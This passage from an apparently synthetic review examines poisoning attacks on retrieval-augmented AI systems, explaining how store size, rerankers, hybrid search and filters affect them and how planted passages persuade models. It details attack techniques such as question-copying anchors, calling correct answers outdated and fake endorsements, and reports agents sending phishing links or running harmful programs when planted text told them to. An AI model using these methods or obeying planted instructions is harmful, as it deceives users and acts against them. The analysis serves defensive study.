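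Shrinking a store can have a larger effect if it also removes relevant documents. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) studied a specialised store of 712,248 records, many of them very similar because they followed the same template. When the researchers subsampled the store, exposure rose steadily as the number of genuine records fell. They attribute the lower exposure in the full store to its size and redundancy together, and limit this conclusion to the system they tested. Removing records from such a repetitive store also removes near matches to a request, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing only unrelated records.

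When a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks added texts supporting the correct answers to its datasets, most of the attacks became less effective. Qian cites the benchmark as evidence that a larger corpus gives some natural protection. But the added texts were about the test questions, so the result is better evidence that having more texts about a question's subject helps. Adding the same number of texts on other subjects might have changed little.

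### When the larger store is easier to enter

If coverage matters more than size, a large corpus with little on a subject should be easier to poison on that subject than a smaller specialist one. Thornton (2026) compared two such corpora in *Semantic Chameleon*, using the same OpenAI embedding model for both. The smaller held 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security Q&A site, and the larger held 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. The target questions were about security, including how to get past a company's login system.

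The attack planted two documents that work together, and retrieval counted as successful only if both reached the top ten. This happened in all nine trials on the Wikipedia store but in only four of nine on the smaller security store.

Thornton then ran 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, about one-fiftieth the size of the full store. Both planted documents reached the top five every time, as they had in the full store, so the rate could not have risen. In 50 further attacks on the security store, both documents reached the top five in 38% of cases and at least one did in 72%.

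Thornton attributes the difference to vocabulary. Security terms are rare in a general encyclopedia, so a planted document that uses them stands out, whereas on a security site it is one of many. This is close to the competition account, since a store with few texts about security also has few that can outrank a planted one. The results for harmless questions, which the attacker didn't want to affect, fit both explanations. In the 25 attacks on the Wikipedia sample, these questions returned the planted documents at average rates of 92% to 100%. Thin coverage thus made the planted documents easy to retrieve, but it also made them appear in other people's results, where someone might notice them.

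The trials are few and not fully independent. The first nine on each store covered three questions, with three attempts at each. On the security store, both documents reached the top ten in every attempt for one question, in no attempt for another and in one of three attempts for the third. Two questions therefore account for the whole difference between the stores. The results also show that vulnerability can vary from question to question within one store.

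The number of documents is a rough guide when nothing else is known. A store of 50 documents probably has only one or two passages on most questions, so with k = 5 the remaining places can go to anything vaguely related. But a company with a million files may have only one on its parental leave policy and none on a product it announced this morning. On those questions, a poisoned passage faces nearly as little competition in the large store as in the small one. It is more useful for an operator to compare the number of good passages the store holds on a question with the number the system retrieves.

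Operators often remove near-duplicate passages to save space and give the model more varied context, but this can make a store easier to poison on the questions those passages answer. If five copies of a policy fill the top five places, a planted document has to beat one of them to get in. After the operator deletes four, the planted document only has to beat one of the passages on other subjects that move up to replace them. Removing duplicates may still be worthwhile.

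## Experiments on full retrieval pipelines

Most of the attacks described so far were tested against a search that ranks every stored passage by a single score and passes the top few to a language model. Production systems usually also split documents into chunks, combine keyword search with vector search, rescore the results with a reranker, and restrict each search to documents the user may see. Each step changes either the score a poisoned passage has to beat or the passages it competes with. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, whose anchors did very well against plain vector search, acknowledges that hybrid search and reranking could weaken the attack and that it tested neither.

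### A comparison of 432 configurations

The broadest comparison of pipeline settings comes from Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They tested every combination of the following:

- documents and questions from HotpotQA or MS MARCO
- BM25 keyword search, dense search with a BGE embedding model, or a graph-based retriever that follows connections between related documents
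- a k of 2, 3 or 5
- one poisoned database, two databases with poison in one, or two with poison in both
- chunks of 512 or 768 tokens
- an overlap between chunks of 64 or 100 tokens
- Llama 4 Scout or GPT-OSS-120B as the language model

There were 432 configurations in total. The questions came in 100 pairs, each matching a HotpotQA question with a similar one from MS MARCO, so any difference in results between the datasets should reflect the documents more than the subjects of the questions. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph promoting a wrong answer.

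A linear regression then estimated the average effect of each setting. The table gives these effects in percentage points. The paper lists only the five largest effects for each measure, and a dash marks the others.

| Change | Exposure at k | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| BGE instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – |
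| k = 3 instead of 2 | +4.2 | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 |
| Two databases instead of one | – | −4.4 |
| Poison in both databases instead of one | – | +6.2 |

Attack success rate (ASR) depended most on the language model, because models differ in how readily they follow a poisoned passage once they receive it, while exposure depended most on the retriever.

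These averages combine datasets with very different results. When Pereira and colleagues analysed interactions between the settings, the combination of dataset and retriever had the strongest effect on ASR, followed by that of dataset, retriever and k. The graph-based retriever reduced exposure most on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, exposure stayed high with all three retrievers and approached 100% at the larger values of k. An operator who changed retriever because of the 17-point average might therefore gain very little. The researchers suggest that MS MARCO offers stronger clean evidence, which would mean a higher competition level.

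The wording of the poison probably explains much of BM25's poor result. Each planted paragraph opened with a sentence containing the question and then repeated its key terms. BM25 scores such text highly, whereas Zhong and colleagues' passages, which were tuned for embeddings, had no success against it. The study therefore shows that BM25 is a poor defence against text full of the question's words, but not that it is the most vulnerable retriever in general. The paper also doesn't give the size of its stores, so its exposure rates are hard to compare with those from other studies.

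The second database held a copy of the same documents. With poison in only one of the two, ASR was 4.4 points lower than with a single poisoned database. With poison in both, the two effects in the table add up to an ASR 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database, so the reduction came from the clean copy rather than from adding a database.

The rank condition may explain why even a copy of the same database would help. If the system merges both databases into one ranking and keeps duplicates, every clean passage appears twice. With k = 5, a poisoned passage then has to beat the third-best distinct clean passage instead of the fifth-best. By the same reasoning, a second database on other subjects would add little protection.

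### Chunking

When a system stores documents as chunks, the rank condition applies to each chunk separately. The system retrieves part of a planted document if the document's best chunk scores above the competition level, but chunking can separate the anchor, which resembles the question, from the message, which contains the false claim. The system may then retrieve the harmless anchor while the message ranks too low.

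Pereira and colleagues found no consistent effect of chunk size or overlap on any of their measures. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks are highly sensitive to chunk size, but the two studies tested quite different things.

| | Pereira and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 512 or 768 tokens | 128, 256 or 512 characters (very roughly 30 to 130 tokens) |
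| Planted text | One new attack, a paragraph per question | Three published attacks and one new one |
| Reranker | None | MonoT5 or BGE |
| Evidence on chunking alone | Exposure and ASR | Similarity kept by the best chunk |

The largest chunks in the second study are about a quarter of the size of the smallest in the first. A single paragraph would usually fit into a chunk of 512 tokens, so enlarging it to 768 would seldom change where a cut falls. OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is close to Pereira and colleagues' range, so their result is probably the better guide for stores with similar settings.

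Nie and colleagues measured the effect of chunking by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. For the three published attacks, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 with 128-character chunks and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks.

The low figure is surprising for the black-box version of Zou and colleagues' attack, one of the three, because this version puts a copy of the question before the false answer. The first 128-character chunk of such a text would be mostly the question, so it should resemble the question at least as closely as the whole text does.

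The study's main comparison adds chunking and reranking at the same time. The published attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% to 96% across three datasets and six language models with a retriever alone, and 12% to 37% once chunking and a reranker were added. This is strong evidence that a fuller pipeline can make an attack designed for a simpler one much less effective, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from chunking.

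A new attack in the same paper, designed to survive both steps, kept an ASR of 89% to 96%. When the researchers removed the part of its tuning that guards against badly placed cuts, its ASR against GPT-4o on Natural Questions dropped from 92% to 61%. (The paper's text gives this drop as 11 points, but its table shows 31.) Cuts therefore seem to matter when chunks are very short, at least for text tuned this closely.

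Most systems cut a document into chunks and then embed each chunk separately. In late chunking, the system processes the whole document before dividing the result, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the surrounding text. With chunks of 128 characters, the new attack's ASR was about 80% to 86% with ordinary chunking and 70% to 77% with late chunking, but there was almost no difference with chunks of 512 characters.

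### Hybrid search

A common way to merge keyword and vector results is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank)

In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a passage that ranks third in one list and seventh in the other scores 0.0308, while a passage that ranks first in one and hundredth in the other scores 0.0226.

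This formula changes the rank condition in two ways. A passage that wins the vector search by a wide margin now gets the same credit as one that barely wins. Doing well in only one search also helps much less. A passage that ranks first by embedding and doesn't appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. Any clean passage that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores more than that. With k = 5, five such clean passages keep the poisoned one out.

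However, a passage that copies the question can rank high in both searches. Sung and colleagues merged their keyword and embedding searches with this formula. On NFCorpus, passages that contained the whole question reached the top ten for 91% of questions with the combined search, compared with 88% with BM25 alone and 82% with the older embeddings alone.

Thornton found that hybrid search protected much better against a different attack, in which the attacker tuned the paired documents only for embedding similarity. The final score was a weighted average of the keyword and vector scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the security store, vector search alone returned both documents in 38% of attacks, but hybrid search never did, even when keywords had a weight of just 30%. Scattering keywords through the documents didn't help the attacker in any of 25 variants.

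The protection did not work on the Wikipedia sample, where both documents still reached the top five in all 25 trials, whatever the weighting. Keyword search can push a planted document down the ranking only if clean documents contain more of the question's words, and the sample probably has few documents about bypassing a login system.

Tuning documents for both searches together also defeated the hybrid system, with both documents reaching the results in all 25 trials at each weighting. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for this attack, counting only attempts that also stayed out of the results for most harmless questions. By that stricter standard, the original attack on vector search succeeded just 6% of the time, compared with 38% by the looser one. The combined attack on hybrid search therefore did better than the simpler attack on vector search by either measure. Thornton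 concludes that hybrid search makes attacks significantly harder, but this compares the stricter 20% to 44% with the looser 38%. The combined attack also had an easier target, a sample of only 2,000 documents from the security store, so how well hybrid search would resist it in the full store is unknown.

### Rerankers

With a reranker, a poisoned passage has to clear two bars. The retriever fetches J candidates, and the reranker keeps the k it scores highest:

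s(q, p) > s_J(q) and r(q, p) > r_k(q)

Here s_J(q) is the similarity of the J-th best clean passage, r is the reranker's score, and r_k(q) is the k-th best reranker score among clean candidates. The first threshold is usually low, since J may be 100. In the simple model of a store with ten million irrelevant passages and five relevant ones that score 0.82, a passage needs a similarity above 0.82 to reach the top five but only about 0.54 to reach the top 100. Most of the protection must therefore come from the reranker.

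A reranker scores the question and passage together instead of comparing separate embeddings, so it may give a low score to a passage that ranked high because of a quirk of the embedding model. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects a system. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions per dataset, retrieved 100 candidates with Contriever, and kept five after reranking. The rerankers were MiniLM and ELECTRA, two small public models (this MiniLM is not the embedding model of the same name).

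The table shows their results on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. Because they planted five poisoned passages and kept five, their retrieval measure equals the share of kept passages that were poisoned.

| Attack | ASR, no reranker | ASR, MiniLM | ASR, ELECTRA | Places, no reranker | Places, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 67% | 2% | 5% | 76% | 0.1% |
| False answer alone | 37% | 28% | 30% | 29% | 18% |
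| Zou and colleagues, black-box | 73% | 35% | 32% | 91% | 24% |
| Zou and colleagues, white-box | 44% | 16% | 21% | 96% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 86% | 3% | 7% | 93% | 1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85% | 27% | 27% | 89% | 17% |
| New attack, black-box | 92% | 63% | 67% | 97% | 56% |
| New attack, white-box | 82% | 72% | 71% | 96% | 84% |

Reranking nearly eliminated two of the earlier attacks and cut three others by more than half. It had the least effect on plain false answers with no anchor. This makes sense if the reranker mainly removes the advantage an anchor gives, since some false answers match the question well without one.

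Yang and colleagues call this protection a "free lunch" because the rerankers weren't trained on attacks. But they did train each reranker further on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset, and they appended the user's question to every candidate before reranking. The appended question gives clean passages the same benefit that an attacker gets from copying it. Their comparisons don't separate the effect of appending the question from that of the reranker, so an off-the-shelf reranker without this step may protect a store much less.

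The results also depend on which retriever supplies the reranker's candidates. On HotpotQA with MiniLM, injected instructions succeeded for 10% of questions when the retriever was Contriever and for 64% when it was ANCE, another dense retriever. CorruptRAG-AK's success rate rose from 16% to 57%. This may be because ANCE found fewer good clean passages, and a reranker can only promote passages that the retriever fetched.

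The new attack writes passages to suit the reranker as well as the retriever. Its white-box version also uses the reranker's weights, which raised its share of the five places from 56% to 84%. In these tests, white-box passages did no better than black-box ones against a reranker they were not tuned for, although Yang and colleagues describe them as transferring well. On HotpotQA, passages tuned for MiniLM had an ASR of 66% against ELECTRA, compared with 67% for the black-box version, which was effective without using any reranker. Results were similar for passages tuned for ELECTRA and tested against MiniLM, and on MS MARCO.

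An attacker may need fewer than five passages. With one planted passage per question, the white-box version still had an attack success rate of 59% on Natural Questions and 32% on MS MARCO.

Some systems reorder results for variety instead of relevance. Sung and colleagues tested one such method, maximal marginal relevance, which starts with the best-scoring candidate and then avoids passages that resemble those it has already chosen. It didn't change exposure in their hybrid search on either collection. The ranking of genuine documents improved somewhat, as one would expect if the method discarded some near-identical copies of the poison but kept at least one.

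### How many passages to fetch and keep

With a larger k, a poisoned passage can rank lower and still be included, which is why Pereira and colleagues found higher exposure at larger values. Fetching more candidates for a reranker can have the opposite effect. If a poisoned passage already ranks among the first 40, fetching 100 only adds 60 passages that could outrank it in the reranking.

Yang and colleagues' results fit this. As J rose from 40 to 100, their black-box attack's ASR fell from 76% to 63% on Natural Questions and from 55% to 41% on MS MARCO, but by only three points on HotpotQA. The white-box version was less affected on Natural Questions. The effect could be reversed for weaker attacks, because an attack that only just gets into the first 100 would benefit from the larger J.

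The number of passages given to the model (k) has a mixed effect. With the white-box attack on Natural Questions, ASR was 61% at k = 1, about 75% at k = 4 and 60% at k = 10. Exposure cannot fall as k rises, but the attacker had only five passages for each question, so at k = 10 at least half of the passages were clean unless poison aimed at other questions also reached the model. The share of correct answers was 22% at k = 10, compared with 10% at k = 5. Keeping very few passages reduces exposure but leaves little clean text to contradict any poison that reaches the model.

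### Filters and the effective size of a store

Many stores hold documents for several customers or departments and filter each search to what the user may read. Others filter by date, product or document type. None of the experiments above varied these filters, so their effects on poisoning are inferred from the rank condition.

If the system filters before it ranks, a poisoned passage competes only with clean passages that pass the same filter. It must beat the k-th best score among those passages, which can be lower than the k-th best score in the whole store but never higher. Suppose a store of ten million passages is divided equally among 10,000 customers, so each search covers 1,000 passages. In the simple model with no relevant passages, the fifth-best score is 0.59 for the whole store and 0.41 for one customer's share. A broad attack with a similarity of 0.53 would fail in a search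 of the whole store but succeed in a search of one customer's share. If fewer than k clean passages pass the filter, any poisoned passage that passes it is retrieved, however low its similarity, unless the system also sets a minimum score.

A user with access to one small project folder therefore searches what is effectively a small store, even if the company's index is enormous.

A permission filter that works correctly also stops text planted in one customer's documents from reaching another customer, so far fewer people can attack any given user. The remaining risk comes from places where outsiders can write into a user's own documents, such as an email inbox or a support ticket queue. The Enron test in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, where tuned anchors nearly always worked, resembles this case because the searches covered only one employee's mail. The test had no larger, unfiltered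 mailbox for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the small collection contributed to the attack's success.

Date filters may also favour the attacker, because a search limited to the past month excludes older clean documents but keeps a passage planted yesterday.

Some systems search the whole store before removing passages the user is not allowed to see. This order makes poisoning harder, because a poisoned passage must rank among the top results for the entire store, but it may leave the user with very few passages.

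### Approximate indexes

Comparing a question with every vector in a large store takes time, so many vector databases use an approximate nearest-neighbour index. One kind sorts the vectors into groups and searches only the groups nearest to the question. Another links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links towards closer matches. Both can miss a passage that an exact search would find.

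None of the studies described here compared an approximate index with an exact one, so the effect on poisoning must again be inferred. With an approximate index, a poisoned passage must beat the competition level and also be found by the index. If the index misses a clean passage instead, the competition level falls. Suppose an index finds 95% of the passages that belong in the top k and is no more likely to miss planted passages than others. An attack with one passage per question and an exposure of 80% under exact search would have an exposure of about 76% with this index, or slightly more if missed clean passages make room for planted ones.

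Misses may not be random, though. Tuned passages can lie in unusual places, such as very close to a question or in the middle of a group of questions with few clean documents nearby. That might make them easier or harder for an index to find, depending on its design and on how many groups or links it checks.

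## Experiments that follow the poison to the answer

A poisoned passage that reaches the top k still has to change the answer. Zou and colleagues showed how far apart these two things can be by planting five plain copies of each target question. The copies took all five places in the results, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions from Natural Questions. (They also pushed out every genuine passage, a harm that ASR does not count.)

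The effect of retrieved poison on the answer depends on how much of the context is poisoned, how many correct passages appear alongside it, the answer the model would give without retrieval, and how readily it adopts claims from retrieved text.

### Five poisoned passages per question

Most later researchers compare their work with PoisonedRAG, the main attack by Zou and colleagues. Zou's team chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question and passages of about 30 words supporting that answer. If a model given only one of these passages did not produce the wrong answer, they generated another with GPT-4. The black-box version puts a copy of the question in front of the passage, and the white-box version uses a tuned anchor instead.

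The researchers planted five passages per question, and the retriever, Contriever, returned five passages for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack had an attack success rate of 97% on Natural Questions, which has a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, whose corpora are larger. Across the eight language models they tested, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

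The size of the budget explains much of this success. Poisoned passages filled 89% to 100% of the five places, so the model usually saw few genuine passages or none. The prompt also included instructions to answer from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if they lacked the answer. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how often a model repeats a claim when nearly all its passages support it and it is instructed to rely on them.

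The models are also old. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna all date from 2023 or earlier.

The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer. One such reply said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct one. When the researchers judged the replies by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

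### How much of the context is poisoned

Zou and colleagues also controlled how many of the five passages given to the model were poisoned. The table shows the ASR of the black-box attack.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

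An attacker does not need to poison most of the retrieved passages. One poisoned passage in five changed the answer about half the time, perhaps because the other four rarely all give the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned store and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. A single poisoned passage may therefore contradict only one or two others, because the rest are irrelevant to the question.

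The number of planted passages and the value of k both affect how much of the context is poisoned. In Zou and colleagues' tests, ASR rose as they planted up to five passages per question, then levelled off because only five passages were retrieved. Raising k above five added clean passages to the context, and ASR fell slowly. At k = 50, about a tenth of the context was poisoned, and the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

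### Attacks with a single passage

Five passages on one question are easier to notice than one, and an attacker may get only one chance to add text. Several groups have therefore designed single passages that are more persuasive.

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, plants a passage meant to discredit the correct ones. The passage begins with a copy of the question, then describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template. In the other, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose.

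AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), uses a language model to write a self-contained argument. The model picks out the people, things and relationships in the question and covers all of them in one passage, so that it looks more complete than genuine documents that each hold part of the answer. The model then adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

Both papers report large gains over PoisonedRAG, but they tested it with only one passage per question instead of its usual five. The table compares the attacks with the original five-passage result. All the tests used Contriever, a k of 5 and GPT-3.5, though not always the same questions or version of GPT-3.5.

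| Attack | Passages per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original test | 5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| PoisonedRAG, two later tests | 1 | 54% in both | 60% and 69% | 55% and 47% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 1 | 90% | 92% | 87% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 1 | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 74% | 90% | 74% |

CorruptRAG's single passage did about as well as PoisonedRAG's five. AuthChain's single passage did clearly worse than PoisonedRAG's five on two of the datasets, but much better than one PoisonedRAG passage. On other models, CorruptRAG's attack success rate was between 84% and 98% (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo), and AuthChain's was between 75% and 88% (GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3).

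Better retrieval does not explain these gains, since exposure was at least 91% for every single-passage attack in the table. On MS MARCO, AuthChain had slightly lower exposure than PoisonedRAG (91% against 93%), but its ASR with GPT-4o was much higher (84% against 25%).

Even the order of the text within a poisoned passage can affect whether the attack succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues moved the copied question from the start of the CorruptRAG-AS passage to the end, exposure on Natural Questions stayed at 98%, but ASR fell from 97% to 78%.

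ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, combines the two approaches in a longer story. The planted passage acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturn it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the new one. On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, ASR was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. A single PoisonedRAG passage reached 22% to 46% in the same tests. Lu and colleagues did not run the five-passage version either, and their figures come from small stores sampled from the full collections.

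ToxicRAG matched or beat the best rival attack in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, by up to 11 points. These margins are unreliable, because each figure comes from a single run and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. Two runs of ToxicRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, with apparently identical settings, had attack success rates of 88% and 71%.

The ranking of the older attacks also changed. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded only 47% to 58% of the time, well below AuthChain's 80% to 83%. Lu and colleagues used smaller models. They also had a language model judge whether each reply adopted the false claim, whereas the earlier papers only checked whether the reply contained it. CorruptRAG passages name both answers, so a reply that repeats both would pass the older test more easily.

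Lu and colleagues warn that their retrieval measure counts any planted passage, so it cannot show how often a question retrieved the passage written for it. For most of their results, retrieval therefore cannot be separated from persuasion. MS MARCO is a partial exception. ToxicRAG got at least one planted passage into the top five for 66% of questions there, and its ASR was 61% to 63%. Passages written for other questions are unlikely to have produced the right false answer, so ToxicRAG probably persuaded the model more than nine times out of ten when the question's own passage was retrieved. Its main weakness on MS MARCO was therefore retrieval. PoisonedRAG had the opposite problem, with an exposure of 88% but an ASR of at most 43%.

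### Correct passages and what the model already believes

*One Shot Dominance* tested how well a model's own knowledge protects it, using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. The researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one in genuine documents and mixed these with correct ones. They then repeated the test after adding AuthChain's institutional endorsements and recent dates. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong answer.

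| Share of documents that are correct | GPT-3.5, altered only | GPT-3.5, with endorsement | GPT-4o, altered only | GPT-4o, with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.6% | 71.7% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| Two thirds | 14.5% | 52.1% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| Three quarters | 7.6% | 47.0% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When the model knew the answer and most of the documents confirmed it, a plain false statement rarely succeeded. This helps explain why one poisoned passage among five succeeded so much more often in Zou and colleagues' test, where the model did not always know the answer and the other passages did not always contain it. Results from the benchmark that added correct texts to its datasets also support this explanation.

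The endorsement removed most of this protection. GPT-4o resisted the plain falsehoods better than GPT-3.5, but when the falsehoods were endorsed and three quarters of the documents were correct, the two models gave the wrong answer almost equally often.

CorruptRAG is also hard to counter with correct information. When Zhang and colleagues supplied more of it on Natural Questions, the ASR of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%, while that of CorruptRAG-AS fell only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct sources may not help much because the poisoned passage already explains the disagreement by calling older sources outdated.

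This is hard to fix by making models rely less on retrieved text, because operators use retrieval partly so that new documents can override what a model learned in training. A real policy change also looks much like a CorruptRAG passage. Both state that the old rule no longer applies and name the authority behind the new one, so a model can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

Operators may gain a little protection from the way they write their own documents. *One Shot Dominance* rewrote genuine documents so that each contained a complete chain of evidence for the correct answer, then mixed them with poisoned ones. With equal numbers of both, three GPT models averaged 88% accuracy with the rewritten documents and 80% with the originals. When three quarters of the documents were poisoned, the averages were 83% and 73%.

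Earlier conversation can also weaken an attack. When three rounds of related dialogue preceded the target question, AuthChain's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suspect that the dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer.

### Multiplying the two rates

If the model never gives the attacker's answer without the poison, ASR equals exposure times the success rate given retrieval. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three numbers. Two of its attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, show why the separate rates matter. Each attack planted one passage per question, with k = 5.

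| Planted passage | Exposure | Success given retrieval | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer in one sentence | 99% | 32% | 0.99 × 0.32 = 32% |
| Text laid out like a model's reasoning | 74% | 72% | 0.74 × 0.72 = 53% |

The first attack's high exposure hides how rarely it persuaded the model. The second reached the model less often but changed far more answers.

The difference matters when the operator changes the model or the retriever. If a new model accepted passages from either attack 90% of the time, the first attack's ASR would rise from 32% to 89%, while the second's would rise only from 53% to 67%, because a quarter of its passages would still never reach the model. A better retriever would have the most room to help against the first attack, and a model that accepts fewer poisoned passages against the second.

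### How much the choice of model matters

In Pereira and colleagues' comparison of pipelines, switching the language model changed ASR by about 17 points. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* covers a wider range of models, testing the fixed-answer instruction from its retrieval tests on 12 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, with the same 11 datasets.

The attack success rate averages about 65% over all 132 combinations, and only 25 of them reach 90%, although the paper describes it as often close to 100%. Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions were more vulnerable than the basic versions, averaging 53% against 35% at 3 billion parameters and 69% against 56% at 8 billion. A model that follows its user's instructions more reliably may therefore also be more likely to follow an attacker's. Larger models were not consistently safer. The smallest Qwen3 model was the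 most vulnerable of its family, but the larger Vicuna was more vulnerable than the smaller one.

The authors attribute the lower ASR on MS MARCO to weaker retrieval. But ASR was about the same on HotpotQA, at 53% against 55%, even though their retrieval test had found 100% exposure there and only 74% on MS MARCO. The failures on HotpotQA must therefore have come from poisoned text that was retrieved but didn't persuade the model.

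Models that reason step by step before answering resist some payloads better than others. Song and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A planted command to ignore the context and give a certain answer had an exposure of 95% with both models, but its success given retrieval fell from 68% with Qwen2.5-7B to 34% with the reasoning model. The text laid out as reasoning did slightly better on the reasoning model, at 76% compared with 72% on Qwen2.5-7B.

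They also attacked three larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. The first draft of the planted text had an ASR of 21% to 47%, which rose to between 52% and 80% after up to three rounds of revision. For GLM-4.5 on MS MARCO, the paper gives an ASR of 59%, but the two rates it reports multiply to 52%. To make the revisions, an attacker had to see the model's reasoning and the retrieved documents and then replace the planted text, which requires access that few outsiders have.

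The older attack looks weaker on newer systems. Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, reran black-box PoisonedRAG on four models from 2024 and 2025. With three passages per question, its ASR on Natural Questions was between 39% and 60%. Zou and colleagues had found 84% when three of the five passages in the context were poisoned. The newer models may not explain the whole drop, since Xi and colleagues also used a reranker, which may have removed some of the poison before it reached the model.

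Xi and colleagues' own attack trains a small language model to write poisoned passages, using the target system's answers as feedback. With one passage per question, it had an ASR of 58% to 100% on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only 35% to 56% on the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model, from September 2025, is the newest in any of these tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which could be better at detecting a suspicious passage or more likely to act on a convincing one.

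### When the model can act

An AI agent can send messages or run programs as well as answer questions, so a planted passage can do other kinds of damage. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* measured this in its test on Enron emails, with GPT-4o as the agent. The anchored email reached the top five for every question in each of these cases:

| Planted instruction | Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | One agent | 2% |
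| Run a harmful program | One agent | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | One agent | 92% |
| Run a harmful program | Several agents | 72% |

Exposure was 100% throughout, so the differences come entirely from what happened after retrieval. GPT-4o almost never ran the program when it worked alone, but sent the phishing link nearly every time. The researchers suggest that it is less likely to act on text that looks overtly harmful than to complete what looks like routine email work.

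The result for several agents may have a different cause. One agent read the email, and a second, which never saw the email or the user's question, ran the code. The second agent may have treated the request as legitimate because it came from another agent in the system. A model's caution in a single-agent test is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when the work is divided among agents.

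## Evidence from deployed systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers built the store, chose the questions and inserted the poison themselves. Someone attacking a real product has to find a way to get text into the store and usually can't see what users ask. Public evidence about real products comes from researchers' tests of real software, vulnerabilities that security firms have reported to vendors, and attacks seen in use. Only the tests provide success rates. The reported vulnerabilities reveal more about how an outsider gets text into a store. Well-documented attacks in use are much harder to find.

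### A chat application with seven novels

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE, their attack with tuned anchors, on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that people can run on their own computers. They kept its default settings, uploaded the seven Harry Potter novels as the document store and used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

The test reused the ten passages tuned on MS MARCO's "Potter" questions. Each contained a hostile description of Harry and was inserted at a random position in the first Harry Potter novel. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks, so a planted passage often shared a chunk with part of the story.

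GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how Harry is perceived in the books. For 65% of them, the three passages that the application passed to the model included a planted one. This fell to 5% when the researchers inserted the hostile description without its anchor. The planted passages made 35% of the answers negative about Harry, while the description alone made none negative.

The 65% is 13 out of just 20 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Seven answers turned negative, roughly half of the cases where the model received the hostile view.

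The result is still higher than the laboratory figures would suggest. OpenWebUI's default embedding model is MiniLM, one of the more resistant retrievers in the MS MARCO experiment, where ten passages reached the top ten for only 38% of unseen questions on a topic. Weaker competition from other passages may explain the difference. Seven novels probably make a few thousand chunks, compared with 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, and a novel rarely contains an opinion of its hero that directly answers a question. The attack might have been less effective against a store of reference articles about the character.

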